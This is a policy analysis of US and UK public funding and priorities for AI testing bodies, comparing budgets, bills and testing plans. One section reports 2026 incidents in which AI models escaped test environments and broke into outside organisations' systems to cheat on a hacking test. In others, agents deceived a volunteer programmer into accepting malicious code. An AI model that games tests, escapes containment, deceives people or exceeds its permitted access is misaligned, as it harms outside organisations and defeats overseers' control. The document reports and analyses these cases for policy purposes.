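Members of Congress have proposed larger sums than the White House has, but only in authorisation bills, which do not provide money. The table compares these sums with the request and the current appropriation.

| Source of the figure | What it is | Amount a year for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 explanatory statement | Appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| Fiscal 2027 budget | Request | $27 million |
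| H.R. 9363 | Authorisation bill | $20 million |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | Authorisation, withdrawn | $100 million |
| Great American AI Act | Draft authorisation bill | $100 million |

H.R. 9363, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). During that session, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the $20 million to $100 million to reflect the extra work Congress expected of CAISI. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

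The bill's $20 million is less than the $27 million the White House wants for 2027. House rules allow members to object to an appropriation above the authorised amount. The House often waives this rule, so the lower figure would not necessarily stop CAISI from getting $27 million, but it would give opponents of the increase an argument they don't have now.

In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February. It would also make CAISI permanent and make it easier for the government to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Easier hiring could help CAISI as much as a moderate budget increase, given how many AI posts NIST left unfilled in 2025. A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it never became law.

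Any of these bills that has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Until one passes, CAISI depends on the Commerce Department to keep it and the appropriations committees to fund it. A legal basis would make it harder for a later administration to close the center, even if Congress never provided the full authorised sum.

### Money outside CAISI

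CAISI's budget leaves out most American spending on AI security, because many other agencies also work on it. A few publish budgets that are easy to find, but these cover whole agencies or programmes rather than AI security alone.

| Recipient | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI programme, including CAISI | $56 million | $73 million | – | – |
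| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235 million | – | $450 million | $414.2 million |
| National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |

The Bureau of Industry and Security has the most relevant of the larger budgets, because it controls exports of the chips used to train AI models. Export controls can also affect a frontier model more directly than a CAISI test can, as the block on Anthropic's models showed.

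Both chambers want to give the bureau much more. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the bureau's 2026 budget at $235 million. The Senate's 2027 draft would raise that by 76%, and the House Appropriations Committee would nearly double it, to support the president's export-control strategy. The Senate's increase is $179 million, about 11 times the increase the White House wants for CAISI. Of the Senate's total, $94 million has no expiry date, so the bureau would not have to spend it all in one year.

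Not all of the bureau's AI spending is for security, since some of it aims to keep the United States ahead of China commercially and militarily. Congress provided CAISI and the bureau with a combined $245 million in 2026. The total of more than $420 million adds CAISI's current funding to the Senate's proposed funding for the bureau, which has not passed.

The National Science Foundation pays for some research on making AI more reliable and secure. Its 2026 budget included $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Some will use it to study AI safety, but many will use it for biology, climate science or building better models.

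The foundation's future budget is even less certain than CAISI's. The White House asked to cut it by almost 55%, while the House bill would cut it by 20%, according to the social science group COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate's draft keeps it about level. The House cut would be $1.75 billion, so if even 1% of it fell on AI safety research, the loss would exceed the increase requested for CAISI.

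Some of the government's most specialised testing depends on the Department of Energy. Its laboratories employ people with clearance to work on nuclear weapons, who can judge whether a model's answer reveals something dangerous. CAISI could not easily hire such people or give them the facilities they need. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce on national-security risks whose members included ten of those laboratories, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. If the partners pay their own staff for that work, the cost appears in their budgets, and CAISI's spending understates what the tests cost.

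The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, publishes budgets for many of its programmes, but the total for AI security depends on which programmes are counted. DARPA has paid for research on protecting AI systems from inputs designed to fool them, which is clearly AI security. It also ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software. Those systems could help defend the country against attacks made with AI, but they would also be useful against attacks made without it. CISA's work is similarly hard to classify, because the people who protect networks from AI-assisted attacks often protect them from other threats too.

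The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI systems from foreign governments and other attackers. The NSA's budget is classified. The government publishes total spending on intelligence, but not what the NSA receives or how much of that goes to the center. The center could be spending several times CAISI's budget or only a fraction of it.

Some AI security spending is very hard to identify even in public budgets. The Senate committee has told the Treasury to brief it on the danger that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks. Treasury staff would have to assess the threat and decide how to respond, which is AI security work by most definitions, but nobody is likely to record its cost separately. The Treasury's $59 million cybersecurity fund covers far more than AI.

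Very large AI budgets cause the opposite problem, because a small part of one could exceed everything else. The White House has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure at the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request is mainly for using AI, and Congress has not approved it. But new data centres need guards, secure hardware and protected networks. If these took 1% of the money, they would cost $460 million, which is 46 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

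A full American total would therefore require classified figures and hundreds of decisions about how much of a broader programme to count. The government has no common definition that would let agencies make those decisions consistently. Even using only public figures, the 2026 total could be $10 million for CAISI alone, $56 million for all of NIST's AI work, or $291 million with the export-control bureau included. Adding the research computing pilot would bring it to $321 million and still exclude the Energy Department, DARPA, CISA and the NSA.

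Britain spends several times as much as the United States on its main public testing institute. Across the whole of government, the United States may well spend more on AI security, given the size of its defence and intelligence agencies, although British totals also leave out classified work. The comparison between institutes still matters a good deal to a developer with a new model to test, because money for export inspectors or secret network defences does not give CAISI more people to examine the model before its release.

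## How the priorities changed, and whether the money followed

Since 2023 the two governments have given four main reasons for funding research into advanced AI. The first was safety, defined broadly to include bias and other social harms. Britain switched to national security in February 2025, and the United States switched to standards, adoption and competition with China that June. By autumn 2026 both governments were dealing with AI systems that had acted outside their operators' control. Funding changed much less than these reasons. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million through two changes of name, and DSIT slightly cut AISI's budget after renaming it.

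### A broad idea of safety

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for Britain's institute, set out plans to test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and whether humans might lose control of the models. The institute would also study effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and interference with elections.

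The case for covering all of this in one place was partly practical, because once developers had agreed to let an institute examine their models, its staff could look for several kinds of harm at once. Some of these harms can also happen without an attacker. For example, a model that ranks job applicants unfairly can work exactly as its owner expects and still hurt thousands of people, who may never find out.

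The United States took a similar view under President Biden, whose October 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, workers and consumers as well as weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published earlier that year, listed fairness among the qualities of a trustworthy system. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the framework and the institute remained in place.

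### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but argued that Britain could not have the economic benefits of AI without reducing its risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) described the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications", giving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

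The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team to work with the Home office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse of AI. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the explicit removal of bias from the priorities. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has argued for years that fear of future catastrophes distracts governments from the harm AI already does in workplaces, welfare systems and policing. If a public institute stops looking for such harm, the work falls to charities and universities, which have less money and usually cannot examine a model before its release.

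Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". This claim is hard to reconcile with a founding paper that listed biased outputs, unless bias was such a small part of the work that dropping it made little difference.

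The reply also left open who would test for bias instead. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against unlawful uses of AI, but neither has AISI's access to unreleased models. There is still a reasonable argument for the government's choice, which is that if an institute can't afford every test, it makes sense to pay for those that few others can run. A university researcher can test a public chatbot for bias by sending it a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the answers. Judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes rarer expertise and sometimes classified knowledge.

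### The United States renames its own

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. In the title of its announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was a strange one to make about the institute, which had never had regulatory power.

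Under the same statement, CAISI would keep much of the old institute's work. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence spread through adversaries' AI systems. MacKenzie of ARI welcomed this in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". ARI wanted the office to survive, so it had a reason to play down the change.

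By March 2026 the change was easier to see. In its presentation that month, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping people deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are about security, and both concern protecting American AI systems rather than protecting the public from what those systems might do. Weapons and loss of control are not on the list, although CAISI was still testing whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons.

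Supporters of these priorities see less of a conflict between adoption and safety. They argue that companies are more likely to buy an AI system if they can measure how reliable it is, so good tests and standards help American developers sell their products. If much of the world uses American AI, American standards will probably spread with it. Supporters also fear that China will set the rules if the United States falls behind. But if a test reveals something that makes a model harder to sell, an office that exists partly to promote American AI has a reason to play the finding down.

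The administration went further than Britain on bias. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. Eight months later, NIST still listed the revision as future work. In the same plan, the administration called for tests of whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and CAISI published one on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The United States was therefore still paying for research into political bias in Chinese models.

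### Models that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability and had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) put most of the blame on a research model that the company had never released. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

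Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models got out without having to escape, and they apparently mistook real companies for part of the exercise. The first break-in was in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in cybersecurity would see this as "sloppy".

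AISI had a similar problem in the same month. It was running a hacking challenge and had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, and stopped the runs within about an hour of its first alert.

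OpenAI's case is the clearest example of loss of control, because its models got around barriers the company had built to contain them. Anthropic's case had more to do with human error. AISI's is somewhere in between. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, but AISI had given them the internet access they used, and in some runs faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve honestly.

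The rates are hard to compare. AISI saw unauthorised behaviour in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic reported three affected organisations from more than 141,000 runs. AISI's figure comes from a single difficult challenge, and one model accounted for most of the bad behaviour. Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Neither figure shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, pointed out that Anthropic found its cases only because it looked for them, so nobody knew how common they were. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

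The disclosures quickly changed the politics. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

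### Trump's "hoax" and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump dismissed the warnings on 14 September, declaring himself "the Hoax Buster" and calling fears of AI taking over the world another hoax, like warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he called efforts to restrain the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI's critics were playing into the hands of people who wanted it to fail, possibly including China, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’*.

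Within three weeks his administration was acting on some of the same fears. At the end of September, AI companies signed a voluntary White House Accord, promising to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That order probably explains CAISI's second name change, but it did not change what the center tests.

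On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, who took office as director of national intelligence in August. Its three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The National Security Agency and the health department are also represented. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the choice of Clayton fits with proposals to move testing to the intelligence agencies.

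The force's charter covers threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services, as well as biosecurity. The force must report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend the force's term or hand its work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report on a copy of the charter obtained by POLITICO.

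It is less clear whether the force will recommend new laws. Under its charter, the force is to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report breaches to the government, but also to find ways to improve the government's response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that a temporary task force could replace protections backed by Congress.

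At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, will lead the study. Michael's committee will work out how developers should warn the government about hacks and other failures, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

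Trump had called the danger a hoax in September, but by December his officials were negotiating safety deadlines with the companies. On 3 December the White House said that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

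### Britain's measures of 12 October

Britain's response addressed loss of control more explicitly. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defined it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, and promised to consider covering it through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government would also consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. The paper warned that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. AISI and the NCSC are planning for such an incident.

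The bill is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It could require a hospital to report an attack by a rogue agent but do little about the laboratory that lost control of it. All three July disclosures concerned problems that began in tests, which a law covering only the victims would not address. The government has yet to settle the details.

The announcement also promised support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. It promised more use of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence as well. The Cabinet Office said pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Press reports of that day's speech gave a figure of 400 flaws. The Cabinet Office's figure may be higher because it includes minor or unconfirmed weaknesses.

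Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Twenty months earlier, Kyle had been dismissing the doomsayers. Narayan still had no power to enforce his advice, and the announcement contained no money for AISI. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million 12 days later.

### Where the money went

The table compares each priority with the spending and work that went with it.

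| Stated priority | Money or work attached to it | Did the budget grow with the priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and other social harms | £400,000 British challenge on bias; part of the £8.5 million Systemic Safety Grants | Always small |
| National security | Weapons and cyber tests at both institutes; Britain's criminal misuse team | Not in 2025; larger British sums in October 2026 |
| Adoption and competition with China | CAISI's reports on Chinese models; workshops on adoption | No |
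| Loss of control | Alignment Project; Challenge Fund; Safeguarded AI; National Agentic Security Unit | Yes in Britain, not yet in the United States |

British ministers had never budgeted much for research on AI bias, so there was little to cut. In October 2023 DSIT launched a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which offered up to £400,000 for ways to tackle bias and discrimination in AI. That was 0.4% of the £100 million ministers had promised six months earlier to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was separate from the challenge. The Systemic Safety Grants were larger, but they covered many other subjects. The critics were right that Britain had closed off a possible source of funding for work on bias, and an institute with £66 million a year could have done a lot of it.

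Some research on social harms continued after the renaming. AISI's May 2025 research agenda still included AI's influence on people and society's resilience to it. AISI researchers also helped run *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well chatbots could change the political opinions of almost 77,000 people in Britain. Research on persuasion may have outlasted research on unfair treatment of job applicants because a hostile state could use mass persuasion, which makes it easier to treat as a security problem.

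At NIST, work on social harms continued mainly outside CAISI. The agency's Information Technology Laboratory still runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI and evaluates tools for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The money for this work comes from the part of NIST's AI budget that does not go to CAISI. NIST has therefore given up less of this work than CAISI's priorities alone suggest.

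National security was a priority before either institute was renamed. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research and the American taskforce on national-security testing both date from November 2024, and CAISI still chaired the taskforce in March 2026. The tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers continued under the new names. Britain's main addition was the criminal misuse team, and DSIT published no separate budget for it.

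The British government provided larger sums for security in October 2026, more than a year and a half after the renaming, but mostly for cyber defence and biosecurity. In the United States, expanding national-security testing still depends on the White House's 2027 budget request.

CAISI shifted its work towards AI adoption and China, but its budget did not change. It evaluated DeepSeek's models and compared how easily attackers could hijack Chinese and American AI agents. It was also planning guidelines to help developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. NIST arranged discussions with the White House science office about what was holding back the use of AI in health care, finance and education. These discussions were meant to produce a list of evaluation projects for CAISI.

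The workshops probably cost little, but they take up the time of a small staff. The administration's request better shows what it thinks CAISI lacks. It includes no money for promoting adoption, although some would support competition with China by paying for tests of foreign models.

The official language is most misleading about when work on loss of control began, because Britain was funding research on controlling AI while its ministers talked mostly about weapons and crime. AISI launched the Alignment Project only five months after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and ARIA's Safeguarded AI were together worth about £91 million over several years, including some private money.

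The incidents led to new British spending, including the £40 million National Agentic Security Unit. Some of AISI's extra £120 million may be needed to make its own tests safer. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and it is now tightening that access and adding systems that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Safer tests will probably cost more to run, so the extra money may pay for fewer of them than its size suggests.

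CAISI had also worked on agents, and its first published experiments on hijacking them appeared in January 2025, under its old name. Those experiments tested agents being taken over by an outsider, rather than agents breaking the rules by themselves. CAISI's research on agents that cheat in evaluations was much closer to what happened at OpenAI, and NIST was presenting it in March 2026, four months before the disclosure. CAISI had also asked the public how to monitor agents and limit their access, and received about 400 replies.

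The American response in autumn 2026 added no public money to this research. The White House has given the Super Intelligence Force committees and deadlines but has announced no budget for it. Under the Accord, the companies hire their own auditors. This saves the government money, but the auditors depend on fees from the companies they check, and the arrangement adds no staff to CAISI. The White House sent Congress its 2027 budget request before OpenAI disclosed the first incident, so the request can't have been a response to the incidents.

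If the 120 days run from the first meeting, the force's report is due around 12 February 2027. The stopgap under negotiation in early December would last until late March, so the appropriations committees could still have the report before they settle CAISI's budget for the year.

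## How much government testing is enough, and who should do it

Congress and the White House have not decided who should test American frontier models. The think tank IFP and Representative Jay Obernolte want CAISI to become a large civilian testing body. White House officials have leaned towards a smaller CAISI that writes standards, while companies and the auditors they hire do most of the testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to require developers to submit their models to the NSA. The table compares these plans with the current system, which President Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026.

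| Plan | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Yearly public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | NSA and other agencies | No | No new money |
| Large civilian body | CAISI | No | $84 million to $100 million |
| Standards and auditors | Companies and private auditors | No | Probably small; no estimate |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | No estimate |

### The June order

Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days come before this limited early release, so the public may wait longer.

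The threshold depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI has no role of its own in the scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

Some officials had wanted a stronger scheme. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, they had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold. But the White House ruled out licensing in both its May draft and the final order, and the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

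Outsiders can't tell how well the system works. Only companies that might take part would reportedly see the details (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the details (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who sees a model and what happens when testers find something alarming.

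### The case for a large civilian tester

IFP bases its case on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks by themselves. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA still had no access to Mythos. IFP argues that a properly funded CAISI would spare the government such surprises. The episode only partly supports this, because IFP also points out that the government had more than a year's warning. More testers would not have helped much if nobody acted on their findings.

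A better argument for government testing is that companies have little reason to answer some questions that matter to governments. Governments need to know how capable an open-weight model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. They also need to know how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, what that should mean for export controls, and whether foreign models contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control them. Developers also keep much of what they know secret from each other, so a government without its own experts learns about new AI abilities late and from people with a commercial interest.

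Obernolte gave another reason at a hearing in January 2026, when he said that CAISI's evaluations would give existing regulators a "regulatory toolbox", according to MeriTalk. The agencies that already oversee medicine or aviation would keep their powers and rely on CAISI for technical knowledge, instead of each setting up its own AI laboratory. He also wanted to stop each new administration from creating a new agency.

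Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he has not published a costing. According to Roll Call, he also proposed an amendment to remove his own bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. If the limit stayed, CAISI might be unable to spend a larger budget on the people it most needs.

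### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP's estimate is the most detailed available. It divides CAISI's work into four parts, which together cost $52 million. The staff numbers in the table are each sum divided by IFP's cost per employee.

| Work | Yearly cost | Staff this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
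| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP calculates the cost per employee from a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio from NIST's budget, to cover benefits and other running costs, and rounds the result to $350,000.

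The remaining $32 million covers support staff, other overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which adds 15 to 25 people and brings the pay bill to between $57 million and $61 million. It then adds 10% for overheads, another 10% of the new total for contracts, and 8% for computing. These steps give $74 million to $79 million, somewhat less than $84 million. Reaching $84 million would take about one support worker for every four technical staff. However, IFP describes its total as "up to" $84 million, and the difference is too small to change the argument.

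The extra 10% for overheads may also count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's internal running costs. On the other hand, IFP assumes that an evaluation can run for many years before it needs a major update, so staff can move from writing tests to running them. That looks optimistic, because once every new model passes a test, the government learns nothing more from it and has to write a harder one.

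In its budget request, NIST seeks $16 million for 34 new posts, or about $472,000 per post including contracts and equipment. IFP's $84 million would cover roughly 170 to 185 people, at $454,000 to $494,000 each. NIST and IFP therefore roughly agree on the cost per tester and differ mainly on how many testers CAISI needs.

The total depends heavily on pay, because IFP calculates every other item as a multiple or percentage of it. NIST expects to pay its new researchers between $144,000 and $169,000. At the midpoint of that range, IFP's $84 million falls to about $67 million, though CAISI would find it harder to recruit. If CAISI had to pay 50% more than IFP assumes, the total would rise to $126 million by IFP's method, but the real increase would be smaller because rent and computing don't become more expensive when salaries rise.

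The budget is less sensitive to computing, which costs about $5.7 million in IFP's model. Doubling that would raise the total only to about $90 million. But the computing estimate is the one most likely to be badly wrong. To find the most a model can do, testers have to try it repeatedly with different supporting software, and agents working on long tasks use far more computing than chatbots answering single questions. If CAISI needed ten times as much computing as IFP allowed, its budget would be about $135 million.

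IFP also describes a minimal CAISI costing $26 million a year. It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, including whether they can help people with weapons and cyberattacks, and write basic standards. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or help companies protect their models from theft. The White House's request for 2027 is almost the same size, but officials prepared it before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

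Finding the other $57 million would be difficult without new money from Congress. IFP suggests moving some of it from elsewhere in NIST, but that would take nearly 8% of the White House's requested laboratory budget, and Congress restricts such transfers. It also suggests a NIST foundation that could accept money from industry and charities. IFP would still have Congress pay for CAISI's core work, but companies could end up funding fellowships at the office that tests their models.

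### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

The published totals do not support IFP's claim that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. AISI's £66 million for 2025-26 was about 0.005% of British government spending, which is about £1.35 trillion a year. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year, is about $340 million.

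The answer depends on which figures are used. British government spending includes schools, police and local services, which state and local governments largely pay for in the United States. It may therefore be fairer to include state and local spending in the American total, which brings it to roughly $11 trillion. The £90 million in the table is AISI's average yearly budget if it receives the extra £120 million by March 2030.

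| AISI's yearly budget | American spending used | American equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million | Federal | $310 million |
| £66 million | Federal | $340 million |
| £90 million | Federal | $470 million |
| £66 million | Federal, state and local | $540 million |
| £90 million | Federal, state and local | $730 million |

None of these figures reaches $850 million. Dividing £60 million by the day-to-day budgets of British departments, roughly £500 billion, and applying that share to all federal spending comes close, at $840 million. But the two totals aren't comparable, because the British one excludes state pensions and most welfare payments while the American one includes Social Security.

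Relative to its central budget, the United States still spends only about a thirtieth of what Britain does. This gap is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. A larger country has more to lose from a dangerous model, which could justify more thorough tests. Even so, an estimate based on staff and computing costs is a much better basis for a budget than either figure for matching Britain.

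### Standards from government, tests from companies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, argued in January 2026 that CAISI should focus on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. He did not say who should run the tests. In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which assigns testing to the companies and to auditors the companies choose.

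Each company promised four layers of checks, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company will monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

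This approach has an advantage over a government test shortly before release because developers have access to a model throughout its training. A review before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Monitoring during training could, in principle, have caught the problem.

Good standards could also improve many tests at once. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Even a small office could help every auditor in the country by writing one. Without a standard, an office might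 produce results that nobody could compare with anyone else's, however large it was.

But under the Accord the companies will also meet to write the standards, which leaves CAISI without a clear role in the work Kratsios wanted it to do. The government will not appoint the auditors or prescribe a method, so a developer could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

The signatories disagree about how much the Accord settles. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text leaves room for a tougher system later, as it includes the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by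 Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had already drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, that offered one way to do so. Developers would publish plans for preventing catastrophes, and independent organisations supervised by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Private auditors would still do much of the work, but they would answer to the department as well as to their clients.

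### Compulsory review by the NSA

Rep. Josh Gottheimer objected to the voluntary approach on the day Trump signed the June order. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic had cooperated over Mythos, but argued that the country could not count on every developer to do the same. A voluntary system works best with careful companies, which probably need checking least.

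He and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before their first release, and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to test each model, with one possible 30-day extension.

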